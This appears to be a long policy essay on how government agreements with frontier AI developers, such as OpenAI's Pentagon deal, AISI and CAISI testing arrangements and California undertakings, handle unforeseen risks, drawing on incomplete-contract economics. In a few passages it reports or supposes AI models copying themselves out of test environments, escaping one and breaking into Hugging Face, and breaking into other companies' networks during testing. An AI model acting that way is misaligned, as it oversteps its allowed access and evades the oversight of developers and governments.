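# Government agreements with frontier AI developers over unforeseen risks

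## What these agreements are and how they deal with the unexpected

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A government may sign an agreement with one of these companies so that its defence ministry can use a model, its scientists can test one before release, or its regulator can obtain promises before consenting to a corporate deal. The people drafting the agreement list the dangers they can think of. But the models change, often within months, and if one does something that no clause describes, someone has to decide what happens next.

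Suppose government testers find an unreleased model copying itself out of its test environment, but their agreement with the developer covers only hacking and biological weapons. The developer might be free to release the model anyway, it might have to warn the government, or a committee might have the power to hold back the release. The outcome depends on what the two sides agreed beforehand about risks they did not foresee.

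An unforeseen risk is a danger that the parties did not describe, or could not have described, when they signed. Some risks are left out because of haste, and others because of the technology itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of the second kind from regulation. Lawmakers had drafted AI rules that applied only to models above a technical threshold, based on what mattered at the time. Developers then began to make reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a further round of training by trial and error. Many of the thresholds would have excluded these models even though they were plainly at the frontier.

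Ball expects the biggest surprises to come at the frontier, where society is least prepared for them. Besides work on each known danger, he thinks society needs processes for solving problems as they come up, like those a constitution provides. He proposes a system of private certifying bodies supervised by government, which is very different from a contract between a ministry and a company. But the people who draft such a contract must also decide whether to include processes for new problems as well as terms for known dangers.

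These agreements can use specification, which settles in the text what each side must or must not do in a stated situation, or delegated judgement, which leaves a situation for a named person, party or body to decide later. A red line, the strictest form of specification, is a use or outcome that an agreement rules out whatever the circumstances. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Even these require some judgement. A clause that the parties added a few days later bars the "intentional" use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and somebody will have to decide what counts as intentional.

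### The kinds of instrument

The most familiar type of agreement is the procurement contract, through which a government buys a product or service. For most US federal purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies standard clauses, and either side can take a dispute to a court or a contract appeals board.

The US Department of Defense (here called the Pentagon, though the government has called it the Department of War since September 2025) can also sign a prototype agreement. *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, says these agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules and suit, among other things, new military applications of commercial technology. The parties negotiate their own terms on data, intellectual property and payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other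 Transaction Authority*, these agreements are legally binding contracts, and the different name only distinguishes them from ordinary procurement. If the Pentagon ran a competition for the prototype and the original agreement allows for it, a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. An official may declare the project a success because it reached its technical goals or because it achieved "a particularly favorable or unexpected result". The rules therefore provide for unexpectedly good results, but the parties have to negotiate their own terms for unexpectedly bad ones. DAU lists among the drawbacks that the government must manage risk without the full set of procurement rules.

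The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The agreement, described in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, commits them to share data and ideas, publish jointly, and do early work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such an agreement can reveal a danger early, but it doesn't settle who should act on what is learned.

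The title "memorandum of understanding" gives almost no indication of an agreement's legal force. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the British science ministry, includes a promise of priority access to frontier models for AISI. It runs for 36 months, and its general terms include the words "voluntary, not legally binding". Six weeks earlier, the California Attorney General (2025) had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides consent in writing.

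The Californian document is in effect an undertaking to a regulator, which is a set of promises that a company makes to an authority with the power to obstruct it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the company's commitments as a condition of the decision not to object. A regulator has the most leverage before it consents, so it has to get its terms into the text by then.

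A code of practice gets its force from legislation. A company chooses whether to sign, but the law behind the code applies to it either way, and signing is a recognised way of showing that it complies. A company's own safety policy can also gain force from legislation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a framework meant to satisfy both the European Union's code and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. If OpenAI breaks this framework, it risks penalties under SB 53.

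Signed pledges are among the weakest of these agreements. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its contents in *AISN #83* as voluntary commitments. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls them "morally binding", which is about as far as their force goes. The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in December. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a British foundation drafted them after a meeting called by King Charles III. A company that breaks such a pledge risks its reputation, and perhaps a stricter law later on.

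The value of these agreements depends on what they cover as well as on their legal force. A court can enforce a clause, but that is little help if no clause bears on the event, and a voluntary testing arrangement may reveal a danger that a binding sales contract would not. Voluntary access is fragile, though. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then withdrew the request in October. On that account, British access to unreleased models depended for a time on the wishes of another government.

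### Two directions of risk

Some agreements address fears a developer may have about what the government will do with a model. OpenAI's three red lines, for example, all concern the customer's conduct. The American testing agreements deal with fears a government may have about what the model will do, whether in the hands of criminals or through its own behaviour. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before and after release. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Microsoft said its work with the government would "probe unexpected behaviours", according to Reuters' *Microsoft,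 Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

The worried party, whether government or developer, is usually the one that knows less. A developer may not know what the Pentagon does with its model on a classified network, and the government may not know how a developer's unreleased model behaved in training. A clause about an unforeseen event is of little use to a party that never learns of the event, which is why many of these agreements give the worried party some way to find out. OpenAI kept its model on cloud servers, where it runs its own monitoring, and arranged for cleared staff to work alongside the military users, while CAISI gets access to the model itself.

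OpenAI limits the Pentagon's use of its models in one agreement and accepts government testing of them in another. The departments involved have different aims, and even a single official can consistently want fewer limits on the government's use of a model and more scrutiny of the model before criminals can get access to it.

### Four devices for open situations

A broad standard sets a test instead of listing cases, so it applies even to uses that nobody thought of in advance. OpenAI's contract, for example, lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a standard known in the field as all lawful uses. The difficulty is in applying the test, especially to a capability so new that no legislature has dealt with it. A standard in OpenAI's undertakings has a similar weakness. On "safety and security" issues, the directors of its for-profit company may consider only the mission,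 not shareholders' profits, but Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained how broadly it interprets that phrase.

Another device is a duty to notify and renegotiate. The parties admit that they cannot settle the matter yet and promise to talk before anything changes. If the Pentagon's intelligence agencies want OpenAI's services, they need a new agreement. The California Attorney General must receive at least 21 days' written notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to any of four changes: a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed. Such a duty covers only the events it lists, so a dangerous model would not trigger the 21-day notice, although the company's senior staff must also meet the attorney general's office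 every quarter and keep it informed about operations.

The parties can also give one side the right to decide. OpenAI reports that it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, meaning the trained refusals, classifiers (programs that flag or block certain requests) and monitoring that a developer runs around its model. When an unexpected use appears, the company can adjust a classifier the same day without asking anyone. Neither side has to describe the danger, but the other side must accept the result. This discretion can also conflict with other terms, and the clauses that OpenAI has published do not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The Californian undertakings contain a clearer example. If OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company cannot agree on what staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the view of the nonprofit's board prevails.

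The remaining device is a standing body, such as a committee, board or working group, that exists before a problem arises and continues after it. Its members can get to know the technology and the people involved before an emergency, and nobody has to invent a procedure during one. How useful the body is depends on what it is allowed to do.

### What a standing body can do

An advisory body has the least power, since it can only make recommendations. An oversight body can at least inspect, and in some cases it can delay or stop a decision.

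| Power | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Advise | The Pentagon plans a working group of developers, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI expects to be a forum for dialogue on new capabilities. |
| Inspect | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. |
| Delay | The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board twice formally requested the delay of a model, as Not For Private Gain reports from its chair's court testimony. |
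| Stop | The same committee may halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, under the terms that the California Attorney General signed. |

On paper, being able to inspect a model is very different from being able to delay its release. The American institute that became CAISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full text was not public and that the announcement named no consequence for a company that ignored the results. The parties have since renegotiated those agreements. NIST says they allow flexibility to respond to advances in AI, but the improvements it expects from developers are still voluntary.

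In practice, inspection can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee, testified that on many other occasions its members had asked for more data before a final review, and that waiting for the data had held a model back. A body may therefore have more influence than its formal powers suggest if it has a right to information and a place in the release schedule, and less if it has neither.

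Besides the rung, it matters who the body belongs to and what it may look for. The committee that can stop a release belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit. The attorney general can go to court over the agreement, but the agreement leaves the decision to halt a model with the committee. CAISI now operates under a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave some room for other risks, but a risk that can already be demonstrated is seldom unforeseen, and testers who keep closely to that remit will mostly be checking for dangers that somebody has already named.

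### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American officials. In the same few weeks, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, as Reuters reported. Anthropic was not among them because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. American law had not kept up with these developments. In May, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have provided it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Much of the American government's influence over what happened next therefore depended on what companies had agreed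 to sign.

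## When to write a rule and when to leave a decision open

Like a power company that orders coal for the next twenty years, the people who draft AI agreements can't foresee everything that might happen during the contract. Since the 1980s, economists have studied what the parties to long contracts should settle in writing and what they should leave for later. Most of their models are simple enough to work through with small numbers. But these economists were mostly thinking of private firms, and some of their results change when one party is a government.

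### Why contracts have gaps

An incomplete contract does not settle what happens in every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons that economists and lawyers have given for such gaps. The parties may fail to imagine an event, may decide that working out a clause for it would cost more than it is worth, or may leave it out because no court could verify at a reasonable cost that it had happened. Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. The paper gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, yet neither party would expect it to apply as written in those cases.

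Nobody can list the abilities that a frontier AI model will have after another year of training, and few lawyers would draft clauses for dozens of unlikely accidents. A clause against a model "deceiving its operators" would be hard to enforce, because a judge would have to establish what happened inside a system that its developers only partly understand.

Other gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party such as an arbitrator supply the missing term once the facts are clear. A party may also keep quiet about a danger it knows of because raising it would reveal information that weakens its position. A developer that has seen worrying behaviour in training could have this motive when it negotiates with a government. A duty to disclose would then do more good than careful drafting, because one side did foresee the risk.

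### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list in the contract, and residual control rights, which are rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, the residual control rights over an asset belong to its owner. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run and the contract has no term for one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

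A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, so it can refuse a use that the contract does not cover. It gives up much of that right if it agrees to an "all lawful uses" clause.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, shows why the right to decide matters, using the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract doesn't define purity because there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem. The mine may supply high-ash coal without breaking the contract, and its owner can charge a high price for switching because the plant has no other cheap source. Economists call this a hold-up. A power company that foresees it may build the plant somewhere less convenient, and the poorer location is then the real harm from the gap in the contract. If the company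 owned the mine, it could order low-ash coal. A ministry that rebuilds its systems around one developer's model becomes dependent in much the same way.

But if the buyer takes over the supplier, the mine's manager becomes an employee and has less reason to look for better methods, because the new owner can veto them or keep most of the gain. Likewise, a developer would have less incentive to create new capabilities if the government could commandeer every one. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody else can run it, and his 1990 work with John Moore concluded that indispensable people should own the assets they work with. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, so a government that seized a model might not be able to maintain it.

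Hart also studied government contracts in a 1997 paper on private prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. The contracts with American prison companies covered food, hygiene and health care in detail but left the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff largely open. A company could therefore save money by hiring low-paid, unqualified guards, and the three economists cited some evidence that private prisons were more violent. They thought the case for private provision was weak for maximum-security prisons and stronger for halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas matter more. On this reasoning, a government should worry most about a developer's residual rights where the developer can cut costs without breaking the contract, for example by testing an update less thoroughly.

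Control can also move from one side to the other. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled a company whose investor takes control from the manager in bad times. As Hart recounts, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often give investors control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An AI agreement could similarly leave release decisions to the developer until a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, and then pass them to a government body. The drafters would have to choose a measure that detects the danger, but they would not have to foresee the danger itself.

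### Delegation in numbers

Many agreements let someone decide within limits. Bengt Holmström's work of the late 1970s gave economists a standard way to analyse this, and *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) presents it as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. The person with the best information also has a bias, so full discretion lets them act on that bias, but a strict rule stops them from using what they know.

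Suppose a developer and a government agree that testers may delay the release of each new model. The right delay varies by model and is equally likely to be any length from zero to ten weeks. Only the testers can tell what it is. But they would take the blame for an accident and not for lost sales, so they always prefer to wait two weeks longer than they should. On a scale where ten weeks is 1, their bias, b, is 0.2. The loss from a wrong delay is the square of the error, so an error of four weeks is four times as bad as an error of two.

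A fixed rule would hold every model for five weeks, or 0.5. Its average loss is the variance of an even spread between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the testers decide freely, every delay is too long by their bias, b, and the loss is b squared, or 0.04. Letting the testers decide therefore produces a smaller average loss than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.29, or just under three weeks.

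A third arrangement lets the testers choose any delay up to eight weeks. When the right delay is under six weeks, which happens 60% of the time, the cap has no effect and the loss is still 0.04. In the other 40% of cases, the right delay is between six and ten weeks. The testers would like to wait more than eight weeks but have to stop at eight, so the error is never more than two weeks and the average loss falls to 0.013. The average loss over all cases is 0.029, which is lower than under either of the simpler arrangements.

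For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. Jia reports from earlier work that no other rule does better when every situation is equally likely. As the bias grows, the cap improves less on the fixed rule and more on free discretion. With a bias of four weeks, the loss is 0.16 under free discretion, 0.083 under the fixed rule and 0.075 under the best cap, which is six weeks. With a bias of five weeks, the best cap is also five weeks, and the testers always choose it, so the cap has the same effect as the fixed rule.

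The comparison changes a great deal when the range of possible situations doubles, so that some models need up to twenty weeks.

| Arrangement | Loss if the right delay is 0–10 weeks | Loss if the right delay is 0–20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same delay for every model, at the midpoint | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Testers decide freely | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Testers decide up to the best cap for the range | 0.029 (8 weeks) | 0.035 (18 weeks) |
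| Testers decide up to eight weeks | 0.029 | 0.301 |

The loss from the fixed rule quadruples, even after the parties move it to the new midpoint. The loss from free discretion stays the same, because the testers still overshoot by two weeks. Laussel and Long (2019) prove a related result, that the decider should have a wider range of choices when the state of the world is more uncertain. This is a good argument for delegating judgement on unforeseen risks.

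However, the last row of the table shows the risk of setting limits. Drafters who expect delays of up to ten weeks will choose a cap of eight. If models then appear that need fifteen or twenty weeks, the testers will know this but will still have to allow their release after eight. A cap written for the familiar range then works almost as badly as giving the testers no discretion. Anyone who sets such a limit should therefore add a way to lift it quickly, particularly if an unexpected danger would call for more of whatever the limit restricts.

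A cap is also not necessarily the best rule when some situations are much more likely than others. In one of Jia's examples, translated into weeks, the right delay is either four weeks or nine, with equal probability, and the testers prefer one week more. The best agreement allows only delays of four or nine weeks. Testers who would like five weeks then choose four, and those who would like ten choose nine, so every model gets the right delay, which no cap can achieve.

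With unforeseen risks, the drafters may not know the probabilities. Jia finds that drafters who know only the average, and want to do as well as possible in the worst case, should draw the cap at random, because then no single pattern of events is the worst for every cap they might draw. Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows for even less knowledge. In one version of its best rule, which also involves chance, the decider can always take a default action but cannot take one that is only slightly higher. An agreement could apply this idea by allowing either a standard review or a much longer one, with nothing in between. Testers who wanted only an extra week would keep to the standard review, and a serious danger could still lead to the long one.

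The parties may be just as unsure about the decider's bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a single cap for everyone is still best if large errors are sufficiently more harmful than small ones. That condition seems likely to hold when large errors are catastrophic.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Holmström assumed in his model that the person named in the contract as the decision-maker actually makes the decision. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole questioned this in 1997 by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, because rejecting it without knowing the alternatives could leave both of them worse off.

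Suppose a government panel has the formal right to stop a release, but finds out for itself whether a model is safe in only 30% of cases, while the developer, working independently, finds out in 90%. If the panel follows the developer's advice whenever it has no findings of its own, the developer in effect decides 63% of releases (0.7 × 0.9) and the panel 30%. In the remaining 7%, neither knows whether the model is safe. If the panel improves its testing enough to find out in 60% of cases, the developer's share falls to 36%, even though the panel's formal powers are the same. A right to inspect, with the staff to use it, can therefore be worth more than a right to stop a release.

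It makes sense for the panel to defer to the developer only while their interests are close enough. If the panel suspects that the developer would recommend release regardless of the evidence, the panel may do better to refuse release whenever it is uninformed. This gives the developer a reason to produce evidence that the panel can check.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates who expect a superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good options. Similarly, a developer might look less hard for dangers if every discovery led a government to intervene. An agreement that relies on the developer's findings therefore has to reward the search, or at least require it.

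### Rules, standards and failed proxies

Lawyers have a similar debate about how precise a legal command should be. In Louis Kaplow's 1992 analysis, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard that a court may have to interpret after a crash. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. If a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 for each case, and a standard costs 10 to draft and 10 for each case, the rule is cheaper once there are more than ten cases. Common events therefore justify the cost of drafting a rule, but an event that has never happened usually does not. However, a standard gives a developer less warning of what a court or official will later hold against it.

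Most rules also depend on a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what the drafters care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the speed limit to show why people accept imperfect proxies. A limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and the police can enforce it consistently. A proxy becomes a problem when technology changes and it stops serving its purpose.

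In one of the article's cases, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so legally they were never in orbit. The missiles could have reached the United States while avoiding its early-warning system. The two governments did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

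American music law failed more completely. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was obsolete within six years. It charged royalties on digital recorders because Congress expected digital tape to become the standard, but its definition of a recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the act did not apply because the player took its music from hard drives. A proxy can also cover too much. Congress aimed a 1998 ban on tools for breaking copy protection at physical "black boxes", but courts applied it to software and web links, which raised free-speech problems that Congress had not expected.

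The article presents these cases as representative, but a handful of failures can't show how often proxies fail. It recommends using few proxies, reviewing rules frequently and stating the purpose in the text. Stating the purpose is easy to do in a contract and helps whoever has to interpret a clause after the technology has changed. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends using technical proxies sparingly and focusing regulation on uses and effects. Ball prefers to regulate the company instead of the model. Developers change their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, but the company remains. An agreement that covers every system a company develops will stay applicable longer than one that names a model or a threshold of computing power, but it will also cover many harmless systems.

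### When rigid terms work better

Hart and Moore found a reason to limit discretion even when both sides can see all the facts. In their 2008 theory, people accept the terms they negotiated as fair but resent how the other side uses any discretion those terms allow. A resentful party then does the minimum. A seller might deliver poorer work, and a buyer might withhold information that would help the seller. Hart and Moore call this shading, and a court can't prevent it because it stays within the contract.

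In Hart's example, a buyer values a good at 20, and the seller's cost will probably be 10 but may turn out to be 16. Under a flexible contract, the buyer chooses a price between 10 and 16 once both know the cost, so they can always trade. But if the cost is 10 and the buyer pays 10, the seller resents missing out on the extra 6 that the contract allowed. If the seller's shading then costs the buyer half of that, or 3, and there is a 10% chance of the high cost, the flexible contract earns the buyer 6.7 on average. A rigid price of 10 earns 9, even though the deal falls through whenever the cost is high. The flexible contract is better only if the chance of the high cost is above about 43%.

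Hart tested the theory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder, using students as buyers and sellers. Shading cost sellers a little money, so purely self-interested sellers would never have done it, and buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract. Instead, buyers often chose the rigid price and earned more from it. Sellers shaded significantly under the flexible contract when production costs were low, and rarely under the rigid one. A further experiment let buyers explain in advance how they would set the price. This made flexible contracts work better, but the trade-off remained.

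These were laboratory games played by students, and a company's lawyers may take offense less easily. But a developer that feels badly treated can hand over only the data the agreement requires, and government testers depend heavily on its cooperation. If an agreement leaves a decision to one side, that side would be wise to explain beforehand how it intends to decide.

### Promises that no court enforces

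A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value the future relationship, whether or not a court would enforce it. Each party can compare what it would gain by breaking the understanding with what it would lose afterwards. Let g be the one-off gain from breaking it, v the yearly benefit of cooperation, and δ (delta) the weight that the party gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If a breach ends cooperation for good, the party loses δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). It keeps its word as long as

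g ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to each party and a breach would bring in 50. A patient party with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 keeps its word, because a breach would forfeit future benefits worth 90. An impatient party with a δ of 0.5 would lose only 10, so it breaks the understanding. With these stakes, the understanding holds only if both parties have a δ of at least 0.83.

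δ also has to reflect the chance that the relationship will end anyway. If an official is as patient as the first party but has a one-in-three chance of leaving office each year, the effective δ is 0.6 (0.9 × 2/3), and the future is worth only 15. A company that is short of money, or expects a rival to overtake it, may be in a similar position.

Unforeseen events threaten relational contracts by changing g, the gain from breaking a promise. If a developer has promised to delay a new model but would gain 100 by releasing it, even a patient developer does better by releasing it. Years of good behaviour at ordinary stakes are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when the stakes are much higher.

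Repeated dealings can still support delegation. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) modelled a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents who are better informed but biased. They found the best arrangement for every degree of patience the principal might have. These arrangements resembled familiar ones, including central control and discretion up to a threshold.

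### An objection from within economics

All of this assumes that gaps in a contract do harm, but Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that they need not. The parties ultimately care about how well off they are, so they can write a contract about payoffs alone and fill in the physical details once an event has happened. A ministry and a developer may be unable to describe a future capability, but in principle they could agree how well off each should be if one appeared that was very valuable and moderately expensive to secure.

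The difficulty is getting both sides to tell the truth when the time comes. Hart uses the coal mine to explain one procedure economists have devised for this. The mine's manager knows what it costs to supply low-ash coal. Suppose she says it costs 16 and the power company believes it costs 10. The company can challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to supply the coal at 13, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is really 10, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the company collects the fine. If it is 16, she refuses, and the company has to pay a fine too. Since both can work this out in advance, the manager tells the truth and the company has no reason to challenge her.

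Maskin and Tirole's result holds if the parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs, and if they either commit not to renegotiate or are risk-averse. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) saw a tension in the literature between rationality and the costs of writing contracts, because the literature's models assume that people cannot describe future events but can calculate what those events will be worth to them.

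Hart accepts much of the criticism but concludes that people are not fully rational, because eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper he knew of no real contract that used such a procedure. Judges might at first have refused to enforce one, but he thinks they would have learned to if it worked. Hart and Moore had earlier offered a more conventional defence in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), with a model in which gaps do matter. The model assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate, and Hart later admitted that he was not comfortable with these assumptions. *Unforeseen Contingencies* instead models people who can compute their expected payoffs but cannot describe the relevant events even approximately, because the best contract depends on too many small features of the situation. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies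 and Incomplete Contracts*, accepts that indescribable events can matter if the conditions of the theorem fail.

Those conditions probably fail for frontier AI. The parties would have to assign probabilities to the cost of dangers that nobody has thought of. Maskin and Tirole also assume that both sides learn the facts after the event, but the government may not if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Drafters can still use their main idea, because they can often describe an event's consequences without describing its cause. For example, a duty to report any incident that causes more than a certain amount of damage would apply to accidents that nobody had imagined.

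### What changes when one party is a government

Grossman and Hart define an owner's rights as all those that the owner has not given away and that nobody, including the government, has taken by force. Their theory deals little with rights taken by force. That exception matters when the customer is a government, because a legislature can override a right that a developer reserved in its contract. It can also change what a clause means without changing the text. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" covers more whenever the law permits more, and the customer is part of the state that makes the law. The developer has some protection because a ministry usually can't legislate alone and may lose in court.

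A private buyer who dislikes a contract term can take its business elsewhere, but a government can also punish the supplier by opening investigations or restricting exports. If a clause is worth 50 to a developer and it expects to lose 60 from retaliation, it will not enforce the clause, even if its legal position is sound. The models of residual control do not include retaliation, since they rest on the assumption that each side can safely use the rights it holds.

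An election can suddenly change the decider's bias. A developer may leave a decision to officials it trusts and then find that their successors want something very different. Laussel and Long studied a similar problem, in which voters write a constitution without knowing future circumstances or the preferences of the politician who will face them. The voters do best to set both a floor and a cap and let the politician choose anything in between. An agreement that has to outlast an election may likewise need limits on both sides, even if the present officials are biased in only one direction.

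The contract models also measure a contract by its benefit to the people who sign it, and most of those at risk from a frontier model are not among them. A defence ministry that wants a model quickly and a developer that wants to sell it may both gain by leaving a danger unexamined, and neither would then have a reason to renegotiate.

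## Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Little was known about the terms until an American news site sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to help the Pentagon anticipate risks that nobody had yet identified. Within eight months, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over two uses that both sides could describe clearly.

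### How the agreements dealt with future risks

All four agreements contained an information-sharing provision. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans, report how their models performed and forecast how the technology would develop. Their engineers and policy experts would also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through a simulated situation.

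The agreements also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict what might go wrong with their next models. The stated purpose was "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks". This contract term is expressly for unforeseen risks but, like AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind, it does not settle who should act on the findings.

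Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers should not judge their own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, which made her doubt that these companies were fit to help build guardrails. She thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also objected on democratic grounds to private companies arbitrating "risk determinations with life-or-death consequences". She preferred independent assessment.

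Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon treats the companies' forecasts as final. Under the clause, the companies only provide predictions, which the Pentagon can have someone else check. The Pentagon also needs the companies' knowledge, because outside assessors can't study a model still in training unless the developer allows it. Selective reporting is a harder problem, because a developer could emphasize foreign rivals and omit its own testing lapses without writing anything false. An assessor who started from the developer's list of risks would then check only those risks, so the Pentagon would need assessors who also draw up their own list.

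In the winter after it signed, Anthropic gave the Pentagon two unwelcome warnings about Claude, its main model. Anthropic was negotiating a contract at the time, and a supplier's warning during negotiations looks much like a demand.

### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The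 Pentagon worked under these two restrictions for about two years, during which its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The red lines were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had deployed. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the military had crossed a red line, the company might never have found out. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

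In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted his order.

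From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They disagreed partly over exceptions, which Anthropic believed would let the military set aside the limits in the Pentagon's compromise wording. For example, a clause that banned mass surveillance "except where the law permits it" would add no limit to a clause permitting all lawful uses.

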